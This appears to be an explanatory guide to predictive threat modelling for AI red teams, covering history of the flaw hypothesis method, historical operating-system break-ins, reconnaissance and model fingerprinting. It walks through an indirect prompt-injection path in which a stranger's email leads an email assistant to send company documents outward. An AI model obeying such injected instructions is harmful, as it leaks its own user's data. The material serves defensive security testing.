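# Predicting where an AI system is weak before attacking it: hypothesis-driven threat modelling for red teams

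## What it means to model an AI system before attacking it

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system with its owner's agreement to find its weaknesses before a real attacker does. CSET (2025), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, traces the term to military war games in which American "blue teams" faced "red teams" playing the enemy. Computer security adopted the term for exercises in which skilled attackers try to break into a particular network, and AI developers then adopted it with a looser meaning. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines AI red teaming as a structured testing effort, often using adversarial methods, to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system. CSET observes that many people use the term simply to mean a group of testers who try to make a model produce output its developer does not want.

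A red team can study an AI system's design and behaviour, predict where attacks should succeed, and choose attacks that test those predictions, rather than starting with whatever worked on other systems. A predictive threat model is a description of the system together with these predictions and the reasons for them. The idea is older than modern AI. In the 1970s, security testers using the flaw hypothesis methodology listed suspected flaws before testing for them.

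### The target is a whole system

The target of an exercise is the AI system under test, and the model is only one part of it. Consider an assistant that a company adds to its email program. A large language model reads and drafts messages, and the developer has given it standing instructions, called the system prompt. The assistant also has tools for searching, reading and sending mail, access to a store of company documents, and perhaps a filter that checks outgoing text for account numbers. The harness is the software around the model that feeds it input, runs its tool calls and keeps its memory. The model can only produce text requesting that an email be sent, and the harness then sends the email or blocks it. A system that repeats this loop, feeding each result into the model's next input, is an agent.

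*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) points out that parts that are safe alone can combine into a vulnerable system, and that proper controls can make a secure system out of insecure parts. If the email assistant's model follows any instruction it reads, the damage stays limited as long as the harness blocks mail to unknown addresses. If the harness sends anything on request, the company depends entirely on the model. According to CSET, most exercises nevertheless test a model in isolation because testers have limited time. CSET gives the example of an application that exchanges data with a weather service or a search engine. Testers who attack only the model will miss failures that arise in the exchange.

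A trust boundary is a point where data or control passes between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust. No Starch Press' *AI Threats*, a book chapter on securing AI systems, diagrams an AI service with three zones. The user's browser is low-trust because the user may be malicious. The layer that checks credentials and passes requests along is medium-trust, and the model and databases behind it are high-trust. In the email assistant, a stranger's message crosses a trust boundary when the harness copies it into the model's input. A password check identifies the user but not the author of the text the assistant reads, so the model, which is in the high-trust zone, still ends up processing low-trust text.

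### Attacks, access and success rates

According to NIST, many weaknesses of language-model applications arise because data and instructions reach the model through the same channel. A similar flaw has affected databases for decades, letting attackers type commands into form fields meant only for data.

A jailbreak is input from a user that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a user might present a forbidden request as lines for a character in a role-play. In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in a model's input. The injection is direct when the attacker is the user, such as a customer who tells a shop's chatbot to ignore the shop's instructions and reveal them. It is indirect when the instructions arrive through content such as a web page or email. NIST describes an email assistant that reads a malicious message and forwards private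 mail to the attacker. The victim of an indirect injection is usually the assistant's own user, who did nothing unusual.

Attackers can put jailbreak methods inside injected content, but jailbreaks and prompt injections defeat different protections. Forwarding an email is an ordinary task for an email assistant and becomes harmful only because of who asked for it. Training a model to refuse dangerous topics may therefore do little against an injected instruction to forward an email, and a team that has tested only for jailbreaks has learned little about whether such an instruction would work.

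Testers and attackers also differ in what they know. White-box access means full inside knowledge of the target. A developer's own team, for example, might have the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) and all the surrounding code. Black-box access means no inside knowledge, as with an outsider who has only an ordinary subscription. Grey-box access lies between the two, as with a contractor who receives the system prompt and the list of tools but no weights. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical, and says the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst case. A red team can combine white-box and black-box methods by reading the code to decide where to look, then attacking only through channels that an outsider could reach.

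The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of test cases, in which the judged harmful outcome occurs. The choice between attempts and cases can change the figure a lot. Suppose a team writes 20 test cases for the email assistant and tries each one ten times. If 10 of the 200 attempts leak a document, across 8 of the cases, the rate is 5% by attempt and 40% by case. The judging also needs scrutiny. CSET surveyed 23 red-teaming tools and related resources. Of the 18 that could run tests directly, more than half offered an AI model as the judge. Their documentation contained no discussion of how reliable the AI judges' scores were.

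### Two meanings of "threat model"

In research papers, a threat model usually states what an attacker wants, knows and can do. In *SoK* (2026), a study of how well language models resist jailbreaks, the black-box attacker sees the model's replies and adapts to them, while the white-box attacker also has the model's parameters. Neither can retrain the model or write the opening of its answer. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) separates access to the model from knowledge of the task. All the attackers know the agent's prompt templates and tools, some have the model's weights, and some know exactly what the user will ask for, including file names. In *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026), the attacker can inspect the public tool interface but not the private instructions or safety logic. In an indirect attack, the attacker may edit only one piece of untrusted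 content, and the user's harmless task stays the same.

Researchers need statements like these because the meaning of a 40% success rate depends on whether the attacker has the weights or is a stranger sending an email. But they are assumptions fixed before the experiment starts, and no result can show them to be false. They would also fit many products equally well. Someone who knew only that the attacker can send email and cannot see the system prompt could not tell where the email assistant is weak.

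A predictive threat model includes such a description of the attacker and adds testable claims about one target. Each claim, called a vulnerability hypothesis, states that a named mechanism makes the target fail under a named condition. For the email assistant, one hypothesis might be that it will send company documents to an outside address when an incoming email instructs it to, because the model acts on instructions in mail and the harness runs every send request without asking the user. The enabling condition is what must be true of the target for the attack to work, here the missing confirmation step. The attack path is the feasible chain of steps from something the attacker controls to a harmful action by the target. In this case it runs from the stranger's email to the model's input, then to a document search, and finally to a sent message.

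Before the test, the team also names a falsifier, an observation that would count against the hypothesis. One example would be the harness holding every outside message for the user's approval. A single failed attack would be much weaker evidence, because the attack may have been poorly worded.

### How the threat model shapes the test

CSET's guide to designing red-teaming exercises defines a threat model in a way that falls between the two meanings. The threat model describes the AI system, the weaknesses that matter, the circumstances that could expose them and the people involved. It also sets what testers may try and what counts as a harmful result. One of the guide's examples is a company assistant much like the one above. The entry lists what the assistant may do (read, write and send email, and see private data), who might attack it, the suspected weakness (following hidden instructions),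 the resulting harm and a possible defence. For a general chatbot that gives false legal advice, the entry instead describes ordinary users with no bad intentions, and the harm comes when they act on the advice.

The guide compares choosing red-team tools to a bank testing its vault. A bank that worries about burglars gives its red team lockpicks and rope, while one that worries about a con artist talking an employee into opening the vault provides personnel files. Lockpicks would be useless to the con artist and might expose the deception. A bank that equips its testers for the wrong threat can get a false sense of security. CSET sees the same danger in AI testing, because every software tool has a threat model built into it. A tool that uses prompt injection to make an assistant leak information by email will not fully represent the risk that the same assistant destroys digital infrastructure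 on its own while serving a well-meaning user.

The most common alternative to prediction is to run a fixed list of attacks. The guide's typical example is Garak, a tool from the chip company NVIDIA that comes with ready-made inputs and a threat model centred on prompt injection. Such tools are convenient and can run large numbers of tests. They also let a team compare two versions of a product on the same attacks, and they may catch a weakness that nobody predicted. Because their data is static, they are poor at testing how a system handles long conversations or attackers who adapt. With Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, a team can build tests around its own threat model, but it has to supply the data and write the code.

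Suppose a fixed list of jailbreaks, all typed into the chat window, succeeds 2% of the time against the email assistant. The team has learned nothing about the path through incoming mail, because no item on the list used it. A prediction-led test of that path is informative whether or not the attack succeeds, provided the team stated in advance what result would prove its prediction wrong. But the approach can be no better than the predictions. CSET notes that companies organising a red-teaming exercise already make predictions about their models' effects on the world, and that these influence who joins the team and which scenarios it tests. Harms outside those predictions can go unnoticed. Red teaming of any kind can prove that a weakness exists, but it can't prove that a system has no weaknesses.

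The team first gathers facts about the target from its documentation, its code or its ordinary interface. For the email assistant, it notes that the system reads mail from strangers and can send mail itself. From facts like these the team predicts weak points, stating each as a vulnerability hypothesis with an enabling condition and a falsifier. It then ranks the hypotheses, perhaps by the harm at stake and the effort a test takes, and attacks in that order. After each result it revises its model of the system. If the harness blocks a message to an unknown address, for example, the team learns that this path is closed and that the harness checks addresses, and it may then ask whether calendar invitations get the same check.

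### How much threat modelling AI red teams do

Sinha and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, argue that AI red teams do less practical threat modelling than red teams in computer security. Red teaming takes a lot of labour and there is far more to attack than anyone can cover, so cyber red teams model the goals, resources and habits of particular attackers and look first for the weaknesses those attackers would probably use. They say AI red teams often examine only the model, overlook easier routes to the same end, or imagine threats without checking them against what real attackers do. Critics have faulted jailbreak research, for example, for ignoring other ways to get the same content, such as a web search. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) makes a related complaint, arguing that red teaming properly includes governance and the assumptions behind a design as well as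 technical tests.

The comparison is based on a count of published papers, 99 on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming, taken from an earlier literature review by largely the same group. None of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage (settling goals and scope with the system's owner), scanning or vulnerability analysis. All of them described an attack on an AI component, which none of the cyber papers did.

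This count reflects what researchers publish more than how red teams work. Someone presenting a new jailbreak algorithm has no client to agree a scope with and little reason to describe a scan. Companies seldom publish the details of their testing, so the count misses much in-house work. At least one large in-house team, Microsoft's, does start from what a product can do and where people use it. Still, zero out of 99 supports the modest claim that published AI red teaming rarely documents any search for likely weak points before the attack. It cannot show that teams that do search find more. Sinha and colleagues base that part of their case on the record of cyber red teaming, and they report no experiment comparing the two approaches on AI systems.

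Their advice is also more about the attacker than the target. A team could have an excellent profile of a criminal group and still not know whether the email assistant asks for permission before sending a message. The team can use the profile to decide which harms deserve attention, but it needs a description of the target to know where to look for them.

Some practitioners reject the comparison with computer security because they think AI differs in kind from other software, and that the habits of cyber red teams would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers take the easiest route, whether it runs through the AI or the software. That is a good answer for the harness, where a missing permission check is a specific mistake that someone can find by reading the code. It is less convincing for the model, because, as they acknowledge, AI models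 "routinely succeed and fail in ways that humans fail to predict", and the reason for a failure is often hard to find even afterwards. A red team therefore has better grounds for predicting what the harness will let through than for predicting how the model will respond to a particular sentence.

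## The 1970s method of hypothesising flaws before testing for them

The flaw hypothesis methodology grew out of work at System Development Corporation, an American software company that tested its clients' computers by trying to break into them. Richard Linde and Clark Weissman described the method in the 1970s. Irvine and Levin, in *Teaching Security Engineering Principles*, credit Linde with inventing it, while Weissman (1995), in *Handbook for the Computer Security Certification of Trusted Systems*, calls the method his own. Most of the early targets were operating systems on large shared machines, where many people ran programs at once and the system had to keep users out of each other's files.

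Weissman contrasts the method with functional testing, in which testers confirm that a system's advertised controls work. A penetration tester looks for things the system can do that nobody specified. No document lists these, so the team has to list its own guesses and then check them.

### From study to repair

The team starts by reading manuals, design documents and code. In Irvine and Levin's version, each member becomes the expert on one component and lectures the others. The lectures turn into brainstorming sessions in which members hold back criticism and regularly ask quieter members for ideas. Weissman's teams write each suspected flaw on a one-page form that gives its location, the suspected weakness and a priority.

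Weissman recommends doing most of the testing on paper. A tester spends at most a few days reading the relevant code to work out whether the flaw exists. Live tests cost more and can crash the machine, so the team saves them mainly for flaws that are complicated or depend on timing. UC Davis' *Lecture 20* (2025) adds that testers must understand exactly why a flaw might arise, keep the test simple and be able to repeat it.

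The aim is to find flaws, and Weissman thinks it a mistake to send testers after a particular file, because they then have to build and debug a complete break-in when they could be looking for more flaws. In the early 1980s, a government agency challenged a team to reach a dummy file on a system the agency considered well protected. The team controlled the operating system within an hour, but an error of a few bytes in its own code set a terminal printing endlessly. The agency was convinced and stopped the exercise.

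Once the team has confirmed a flaw, it asks what caused it and where else the same cause might operate. In one IBM operating system, testers traced a simple coding error to a library macro, a piece of ready-made code that programmers insert by name, and the error recurred where programmers had used it. Each confirmed flaw can therefore lead to new hypotheses. The team also checks whether several small flaws combine into a serious one.

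Some versions of the method end with repair. UC Davis usually leaves repairs to the system's designers, who know the system better than the testers do. Weissman has the testers recommend fixes and then repeat the whole evaluation, because a fix can introduce new flaws. He doesn't accept that patching alone makes a system secure, since an attacker needs only one flaw that the vendor hasn't fixed.

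### Where the hypotheses come from

In *Lecture 23*, Bishop (2026) teaches students to look for inconsistencies in a system's interfaces, then compare the system with flaws found elsewhere and with general models of vulnerability. Weissman lists ten sources of flaw hypotheses, starting with past experience with similar systems.

Interfaces are promising places to look for flaws because, as Weissman explains, organisations seldom make anyone responsible for designing them. One Honeywell system let users freeze a session and resume it, storing the session in the user's own files along with the control data needed to restart it. A user could edit that data and resume with full control of the machine. A tester could suspect this flaw from a description of the feature by asking where the system kept its data and who could change it.

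A general class of flaw can direct the search in the same way. In a time-of-check-to-time-of-use flaw, the system checks a value and uses it later, and an attacker changes it in between. A tester who knows the class can look for every place where a user can still reach a value between the check and the use.

Other hypotheses come from the system's rules and assumptions. Manuals state limits, such as a maximum length for a name, but few explain what happens when someone exceeds them. Designers assume that a system starts in a secure state, yet vendors have shipped systems with active training accounts that had passwords and administrator privileges.

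UC Davis describes a class exercise on the Burroughs B6700 that shows how specific a hypothesis can be. The machine's security relied on file types. Only compilers could create executable programs, and any change to a program turned it back into data. But users could copy files to tape, where a header recorded the type. The students hypothesised that the system couldn't detect changes made to a file while it was off the machine. They relabelled a file on tape as a compiler, reinstalled it and used it to give themselves privileged status.

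Weissman puts ordinary coding errors last and calls them unpromising to search for because there is "no logic to them". Many are typing mistakes, which give a tester no reason to expect a failure in one place rather than another, and the method depends on having such a reason. He makes an exception for errors with a pattern, such as a programmer's failure to handle every possible case.

### Ranking the list

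A team usually has more hypotheses than it can check. ATIS's *flaw hypothesis methodology*, a glossary entry from a telecommunications standards body, gives three criteria for ranking them:

- the estimated probability that the flaw exists
- how easy the flaw would be to exploit if it does exist
- how much control over the system it would give an attacker

Testers using Weissman's form grade a flaw's probability and damage as high, medium or low, which gives nine combinations. They also grade the work needed to demonstrate the flaw, which differs slightly from ease of exploitation. A tester with the source code might take an afternoon to confirm a flaw that an outsider would need months to find. Weissman gives less attention to flaws that take a great deal of work to demonstrate, such as those that require breaking a code, even when the damage would be severe. UC Davis bases the order of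 testing on the purpose of the test, so a team worried about outsiders starts with the programs that outsiders can reach.

For systems with weak protection, Weissman expects four people working for six months to write about 1,000 hypotheses, assess the 400 with the highest priority, and confirm 50 to 100. That is one flaw every one or two person-weeks. So even among the hypotheses that experts ranked highest, at least three out of four turn out to be wrong. This is acceptable because a wrong guess takes only a few days of reading.

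These figures are a rule of thumb from one of the method's originators, and he gives no figure for the same four people working without a list. They also can't show that the ranking works, because nobody checks how many of the other 600 hypotheses are true. Irvine and Levin consider the method useful for finding flaws but warn that it can't guarantee finding them all. UC Davis is more critical, noting that the results depend on how good the testers are and that the method gives them no systematic way to examine a system.

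### The Michigan Terminal System

The fullest account of the method in use is *A Penetration Analysis of the Michigan Terminal System*, by Hebbard, Fishman and colleagues. Twelve students in a graduate class at the University of Michigan spent a semester attacking the university's own operating system, which had about 25,000 authorised accounts. The university's computing centre invited them to do it and gave them internal documentation and code listings, and its staff lectured them on how the system worked. The students had used the system for years but had no formal experience of breaking into systems. They acted as ordinary users trying to read or change other people's files or, failing that, to crash the machine.

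The system kept a record for each user's job in an area of memory called the system segment. The record included the user's identity, privileges and accounting data. The operating system hid this segment while a user's own program ran. When the program called a trusted system routine, the segment became available again, so the routine had to make sure the user couldn't trick it into changing the record.

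Early in the project the students found a way to do that. A program calling one of these routines supplied a list of addresses where the routine should put its results, and the routine checked that every address lay in the user's own memory. But the list was also in the user's memory, so the program could make the routine write one result over another address on the list after the check. The routine then wrote the next result wherever the user had chosen, including in the system segment. A small test program confirmed this time-of-check-to-time-of-use flaw.

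The students didn't realise how serious the flaw was until they worked out what depended on the system segment. A user who could write there could take on another user's identity and open that person's files. The user could also change a single bit to switch off the software protection, which gave access to a command that switched off the hardware protection. The user then controlled the machine. Hebbard and colleagues call this a chain of control dependency.

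With this chain, the students no longer had to trace the consequences of each new flaw, because any way of writing to the segment counted as a complete break-in. They could also ignore any attack that required privileges from beyond that barrier. For example, they largely left the input and output code alone, which saved many hours. That code had been a rich source of flaws in other systems, but in this one users could reach it only through system routines.

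The students achieved several complete break-ins. Some made trusted routines write to the segment, and others made the system run the user's code while it still had system privileges. Every direct attack on the file system failed. They also found ways to get free computer time, passwords in memory that any user could read, and a rare sequence of instructions that hung the machine. They kept written reports of suspected flaws, confirmed or not, but published no count, so their success rate can't be compared with Weissman's.

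Hebbard and colleagues concluded that understanding the system had been far more useful than trying to study all the code in detail, but no second team tested that judgement. The order of events also complicates the lesson, because by the students' account they found the flaw first and recognised the structure partly because of it. UC Davis teaches the case as if the testers learned the structure, focused on the system segment and then hypothesised the flaw. The students were also finding flaws at an increasing rate when the semester ended, which suggests that more remained.

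### IBM's VM/370

*Penetrating an Operating System* (Attanasio, Markstein and Phillips, 1976) is a study of breaking into VM/370, an IBM operating system that gave each user what looked like a separate computer. Weissman cites the study when he describes some of VM/370's flaws.

One group of flaws involved channel programs, short programs that move data between memory and devices such as disks. On IBM's machines, a user's channel program could alter itself while running and address real memory directly, so it could overwrite the operating system. VM/370's designers tried to prevent this by analysing channel programs before they ran. Attackers evaded the analysis with what Weissman calls "puns", code that can be interpreted in more than one way.

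The Michigan students had decided to skip this kind of code. A team working only from a list of historically weak components would have given it high priority on both systems. The weakness depended on users being able to write their own channel programs, which they could do on VM/370 but not at Michigan. A tester could establish that from the design before attacking anything.

Citing the VM/370 article, Weissman also describes an attack by Linde and Phillips that combined three flaws he classes as harmless. The system copied a user's instruction into its own memory during debugging and later put it back. A failed copying operation left behind the address of the system's memory map. A program could also regain control while a copy was still in progress. With careful timing, the attackers made the system write the saved instruction into its own memory map, which gave them control of the machine.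 A team that ranked flaws by the damage each could do alone would have put all three near the bottom.

### How far the method carries over to language models

The method works well on an AI system's harness because the harness is ordinary software. A missing check will normally be missing on every run, and a programmer can add it and confirm the repair by reading the new code. Control dependencies matter here too. If the email assistant's harness allows messages only to addresses on an approved list, but the assistant also has a tool for editing that list, an attacker who can trigger the tool doesn't need to defeat the check.

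The method is harder to apply to the model. Weissman's testers looked for breaks in a chain of evidence in which the code should match a specification and the specification should match a security policy. A system prompt may state how the assistant should behave, but no developer wrote the rule by which the model decides whether to obey an instruction in an email, because the model learned its behaviour in training. Even testers who have all the weights can't look up that rule as they would look up a permission check, so they have to run the model to test most hypotheses about it. For those hypotheses, they lose the quick check on paper that made it practical to work through hundreds of wrong guesses.

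Red teams also learn less from a live test of a model than from a test of ordinary software. A model's output is usually partly random, so the same email may succeed on one run and fail on the next, and a small change in wording can matter as much. If an injected instruction works one time in ten, a single attempt will usually fail, so one failure is only weak evidence that the weakness is absent. A single success proves that the weakness exists but doesn't show how often the attack works. Software flaws that depend on timing can also be hard to reproduce, but a tester can often explain them from the code and then arrange the conditions that trigger them.

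Generalising from a confirmed flaw is also less certain with AI models. Testers could find other places to check by searching for every use of the faulty macro. When a model obeys an instruction disguised as a note from the user's manager, testers can guess that it would also obey one disguised as a note from the IT department, but they have no shared line of code to confirm that the two cases have the same cause.

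The same problem affects repairs. A developer can train the model to ignore the manager's note and find that a reworded version still works. The VM/370 analysis failed because users could write a harmful channel program in a form that passed inspection, and plain English offers far more ways to rephrase a request. At Michigan, users couldn't write channel programs, so the system didn't have to inspect them. For the email assistant, the comparable repair is a harness that can't send documents to strangers, whatever the model outputs.

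Testers have also applied the method to people, whose behaviour, like a language model's, is learned and variable. In another case from the UC Davis lecture, a team hypothesised that a company had not fully explained to new employees its rules against giving away passwords. The testers obtained the names of that week's recruits, phoned them while posing as the computer centre, and collected logins and passwords. One recruit's refusal would not have refuted the hypothesis, which concerned why new employees as a group were likely to be vulnerable. A hypothesis about a language model can similarly predict that a stated condition makes a failure more likely over many attempts.

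## Gathering facts about the target

Testers in the 1970s began by reading manuals and code listings. A team attacking an AI system does the same, but it also needs facts that the code may not contain, such as how the owner obtained the model and who can add text to its input.

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (March 2025) has a detailed checklist of facts to gather about the target. The red team starts with system and network diagrams and traces how information moves between the model and everything connected to it. It later turns these facts into risk scenarios and attacks. This version of the guide, which replaced the September 2024 original, adds a worked exercise on a system that looks up documents before answering.

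OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software-security guidance, divides a red-teaming exercise into eight phases in its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026). Two of them, reconnaissance and attack surface mapping, come between planning and the first attack. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described both phases when OWASP released a draft for comment. During reconnaissance, testers collect information about the target's design, behaviour and defences. During mapping, they chart every point where someone can reach or influence the system, mark the trust boundaries, data flows and protections, and compare the map with known types of threat. For the email assistant, testers might learn during reconnaissance that it reads attachments. During mapping, they might then find that any stranger can send one and that the filter on the chat window doesn't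 check attachments.

### The checklist

The team needs to know which model the target uses and how the owner obtained it. The owner may have trained its own model, installed an open one, or rented one that another company runs. A product can also contain several models, with one writing search queries, another answering and a third inspecting the answer, and each needs its own entry. The team can then look up which attacks have worked on each model elsewhere. Those results are less reliable if the owner has fine-tuned the model, meaning trained it further on the owner's own examples. Japan AISI called for customised testing of fine-tuned models in its 2024 version of the guide because they bring in additional training data. The source of that data also matters, since an attacker who can add to the data may be able to plant a weakness. Red teams have trouble finding such a weakness unless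 they already know roughly what to look for.

The system prompt shows which rules the owner relies on the model to follow. Suppose the only thing stopping the email assistant from writing to strangers is a sentence in its system prompt. *AI security testing*, guidance from the OWASP AI Exchange, warns that nothing enforces such a rule against prompt injection. The team can therefore predict that an injected instruction will sometimes override it.

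The team also records what happens to the model's output. If people only read it, a successful attack can mislead them. If another program runs it as a database query, the attacker may be able to change the database, and if the system runs it as code or operating-system commands, the attacker may be able to do much more. For each tool, the team records who made it, which version is installed and what it has permission to do. The installed version may have a known flaw. Permissions limit the damage, so the team should find out whether the email assistant's search tool uses an account that can also delete mail.

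Japan AISI distinguishes between systems that consult no outside data, those that consult an internal database and those that consult the internet. An attacker will probably struggle to reach the resources of a system in the first group, but can plant text on a web page for a system that browses. Internal databases are easy to misjudge because outsiders may have written some of the data, as customers do when they submit support tickets. The team therefore asks who can add or edit text in each source. OWASP AI Exchange recommends introducing test documents through the access a real attacker would have, such as a wiki edit, an upload to a shared drive or a comment on a ticket. It also recommends querying the search index directly with different users' credentials. If the index returns a document that the user has no right to open, the system has already failed, even if the model does not quote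 it.

Memory needs a similar entry. If the email assistant keeps notes between conversations, an instruction that an attacker plants on Monday may affect a harmless request on Thursday. The team needs to know what can write to memory, whether users share it and how long it lasts. According to NeuralTrust, the OWASP manual has a later phase for testing whether an attack can outlast a single session by corrupting memory or tools. The Japanese checklist includes a question about a related risk, that a system which retrains on its users' conversations will learn from an attacker's messages.

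Filters may screen the model's input, its output or both. Some filters compare each input with a database of known attack prompts, so the team has reason to predict that unfamiliar wording will get through. The team also records which inputs each filter checks, since the harness may pass email to the model without running it through the chat window's filter.

Logs help the team interpret its results. If an injected email has no effect, a filter may have removed the instruction, the model may have ignored it, or the harness may have refused the tool call. The three cases look the same without logs, but each requires a different correction to the threat model. OWASP AI Exchange advises checking that an agent can't suppress or alter its own logs while under attack.

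The Japanese checklist ends with miscellaneous items, including limits on how many requests a user may send and the results of red teaming by other organisations. Request limits help a red team predict which attacks are feasible, because an attack that needs thousands of attempts may be impractical against a system that allows ten a minute.

### Settling access component by component

A team rarely has the same access to every part of a target. Japan AISI therefore advises deciding separately for each component whether to test it as a black box or a white box, and treats grey-box testing as a special case of white-box testing. Calling the whole exercise "grey-box" would hide differences in access between components. For example, if the company behind the email assistant wrote the harness but rents the model, the team can read the harness's code but can only send the model inputs and read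 its replies.

Testers' access depends largely on who supplies the system's components. With a rented model, testers may get few logs and no information about the provider's protections. They usually don't know what the training data was either, so it is hard to check whether the model leaks personal information from it. With open-source or in-house components, they can get logs and, for a model, the weights.

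The team must also choose whether to attack the live system or a test copy, which may behave differently. Japan AISI suggests asking the owner of a live system to suspend some monitoring so that the exercise doesn't flood staff with alerts. The team should record every such change, since an attack that succeeds with a protection switched off may fail when the protection is back on.

### Working without documents

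An outside tester can learn a lot from ordinary use. To find out whether the email assistant reads attachments, the tester can send one containing an invented project name and then ask for a summary of the day's mail. If the name appears in the summary, text from a stranger's attachment reaches the model. For systems that retrieve documents, OWASP AI Exchange recommends first confirming that a planted document comes back through the real system, then testing whether the model acts on it. Without the first check, a team may conclude that the model resisted an instruction when the instruction never reached it.

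Similar probes work for other entries on the checklist. To check for memory, a tester can mention a harmless fact in one conversation and ask about it in another. A refusal worded identically every time suggests a filter with a fixed reply, while refusals that vary with the request probably come from the model. The tester can learn about permissions by asking for a harmless version of each action, such as sending a message to an outside account the tester controls.

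Outsiders can also tell some system prompts apart without seeing them. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) compared the conversations of agents that differed only in their system prompts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, its method scored 0.77 with one conversation from each agent and 0.94 with 50, using artificially generated data. It did worse when two prompts had similar meanings. A team could use such a method to notice that a vendor has changed the system prompt during an exercise, but not to learn what the new prompt contains.

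### Identifying the model

Model fingerprinting identifies a model from its behaviour. It relies on traits the model already has, unlike a watermark, which is usually a signal added on purpose (*AdaptPrint*, 2026). *Say Shibboleth* (2026) distinguishes active fingerprinting, in which the tester chooses the questions, from passive fingerprinting, in which the tester can only watch outputs. Red teams can usually use active fingerprinting.

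*LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) identifies language models by adapting a method that security testers use to identify operating systems, which is to send odd network messages and study the replies. A good question draws very different answers from different models, but similar answers from the same model when the system prompt, the randomness setting or the surrounding software changes. The researchers wrote about 50 candidate questions and selected eight that worked well together. Useful types included asking who created the model, making a harmful request to see how the model words its refusal, and mixing several languages in one sentence.

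A small neural network then matched the answers to a model. The researchers trained it on simulated applications, using 75 different set-ups for each of 42 model versions, and tested it on system prompts and settings that were not in the training data. It identified the right version 95.3% of the time with all eight questions and about 90% of the time with three. These figures assume that the target is one of the 42 versions. A second version of the tool stores a signature for each model in a database, so users can add new models without retraining the network. It identified models left out of its training 81.2% of the time once their signatures had been added. *Attacks and Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting* (2025) later used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to choose three questions, and reached 93.9% accuracy with them.

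The tool has more trouble telling closely related models apart. It did worst on Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, at about 85%, mainly because it confused the model with fine-tuned versions of it. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used the same tool to trace models to their parent models. The tool ranked the right parent first in only 5 of 22 cases and among the top three in 11. That paper proposes a competing method, but its result is consistent with the earlier confusion between related models. Fine-tuned models are common in products, so a team should treat a match as evidence about a model's family more than its exact version.

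Owners can also interfere with fingerprinting. When Pasquini and colleagues altered replies that named a model or contained a typical refusal, their tool's accuracy fell by more than half. They then regained comparable accuracy by asking other types of question. *Attacks and Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting* showed that the tool was less successful when a second model rewrote the answers while keeping most of their meaning.

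Identifying the model behind an agent takes a different approach, because the harness adds instructions, supplies tool results and changes what an outsider sees. In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) identified the models behind coding agents from their behaviour on six short programming tasks. The tasks showed whether an agent tested its changes, how it recovered from a temporary failure, and what it did when a written specification contradicted a test. Across 24 models and three harnesses, the method identified the right model 91% to 99% of the time. When the test included models missing from the method's records, accuracy averaged over known and unknown models fell to about 80%. The method also requires reference runs for every model in the same harness, so it suits a developer checking which model a provider is supplying to a familiar coding agent, but not an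 outsider studying an unfamiliar product.

The harness can leave traces too. *Say Shibboleth* describes a method that tells web-browsing frameworks apart by their network and browser behaviour.

### Why a model's account of itself needs checking

Pasquini and colleagues found that asking a model what it is, the simplest way to identify it, gives unreliable answers. They list 14 models that gave the wrong name, family or maker. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini identified itself as GPT-4, and others named OpenAI as their maker, usually because their developers had trained them on text from OpenAI's models. Only one of the models tested gave its exact version. An owner can also put a false name in the system prompt.

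Models often invent answers to questions about the size of their training data or the date of their last update, and different models tend to invent different answers. The fingerprinting tool uses this, because a false answer can still identify a model if it is consistent. Since false answers can be consistent, a tester who gets the same answer ten times has shown only that the model gives it reliably, not that it is true.

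A model's description of its tools and instructions can also be unreliable for other reasons. The model sees the tool descriptions that the harness puts in its input, but normally not the code that checks permissions. Its instructions may tell it not to reveal them, and it may describe a plausible tool that doesn't exist. If the email assistant reports that it can't write to people outside the company, it may be repeating its system prompt, describing a real block or making a mistake.

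A tester can check this by asking the assistant to send a harmless message to an outside test account. If the message arrives, the assistant was wrong. If it doesn't, the tester still needs to know whether the model declined to send it or the harness blocked it. OWASP AI Exchange recommends bypassing the model and sending test requests straight to the software that controls the tools. If the software rejects them, it has a check of its own.

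### Marking each fact by its source

Because these facts vary in quality, the team should mark each one as documented, observed or guessed. A documented fact comes from the code or from a description by someone responsible for the target. An observed fact is something the testers saw the target do. A guess is an inference, perhaps from a similar product or from the model's own statements. A fingerprint is also a guess, even when it is probably right, because the testers inferred the model's name from the answers they observed.

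| Claim about the email assistant | Mark | Basis | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| It blocks account numbers in outgoing mail | Documented | Design document | Try to send a dummy number |
| Text in strangers' attachments reaches the model | Observed | An invented name appeared in a summary | Try other file types |
| It sends mail without asking the user | Observed | A test message reached an outside account | Try a message with an attachment |
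| It uses a model from a particular family | Guessed | Fingerprint | Ask the vendor |
| It can't delete mail | Guessed | The assistant's own answer | Read the account's permissions |

Observation is sometimes better evidence than documentation. Wang and colleagues point out that a provider or an intermediary can supply a different model under the advertised name. Their method therefore checks the name against the model's behaviour and returns one of three results: the behaviour supports the name, contradicts it, or matches no known model well enough to decide. A red team can check other documented facts in the same way. For example, if, according to the manual, deleted files disappear from search results, the team can delete a file and search for it.

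A test message that gets through shows only what the system did that day. Japan AISI lists changes to system prompts, model parameters and security measures among the reasons to repeat red teaming after release. The red team should therefore record each fact with a date and, where possible, a version number.

The marks matter most when a test gives a surprising result. Suppose the team predicts that an attack will work because of the model's family, but the attack fails. If the family was only a guess, the model may belong to a different family, and the team may still be right that the guessed family has the weakness.

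### What knowledge is worth to an attacker

Gathering facts takes time that a team could spend on attacks. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* provides some evidence about which facts are worth gathering. The study paired 20 ordinary user tasks with attackers' goals to make 80 cases in simulated office, banking, travel and team-chat systems. It compared two ways of writing injections. One used the model's weights to adjust strings of characters around the malicious instruction. The other needed no inside access to the model. A second language model wrote an injection, received the target's response and tried again.

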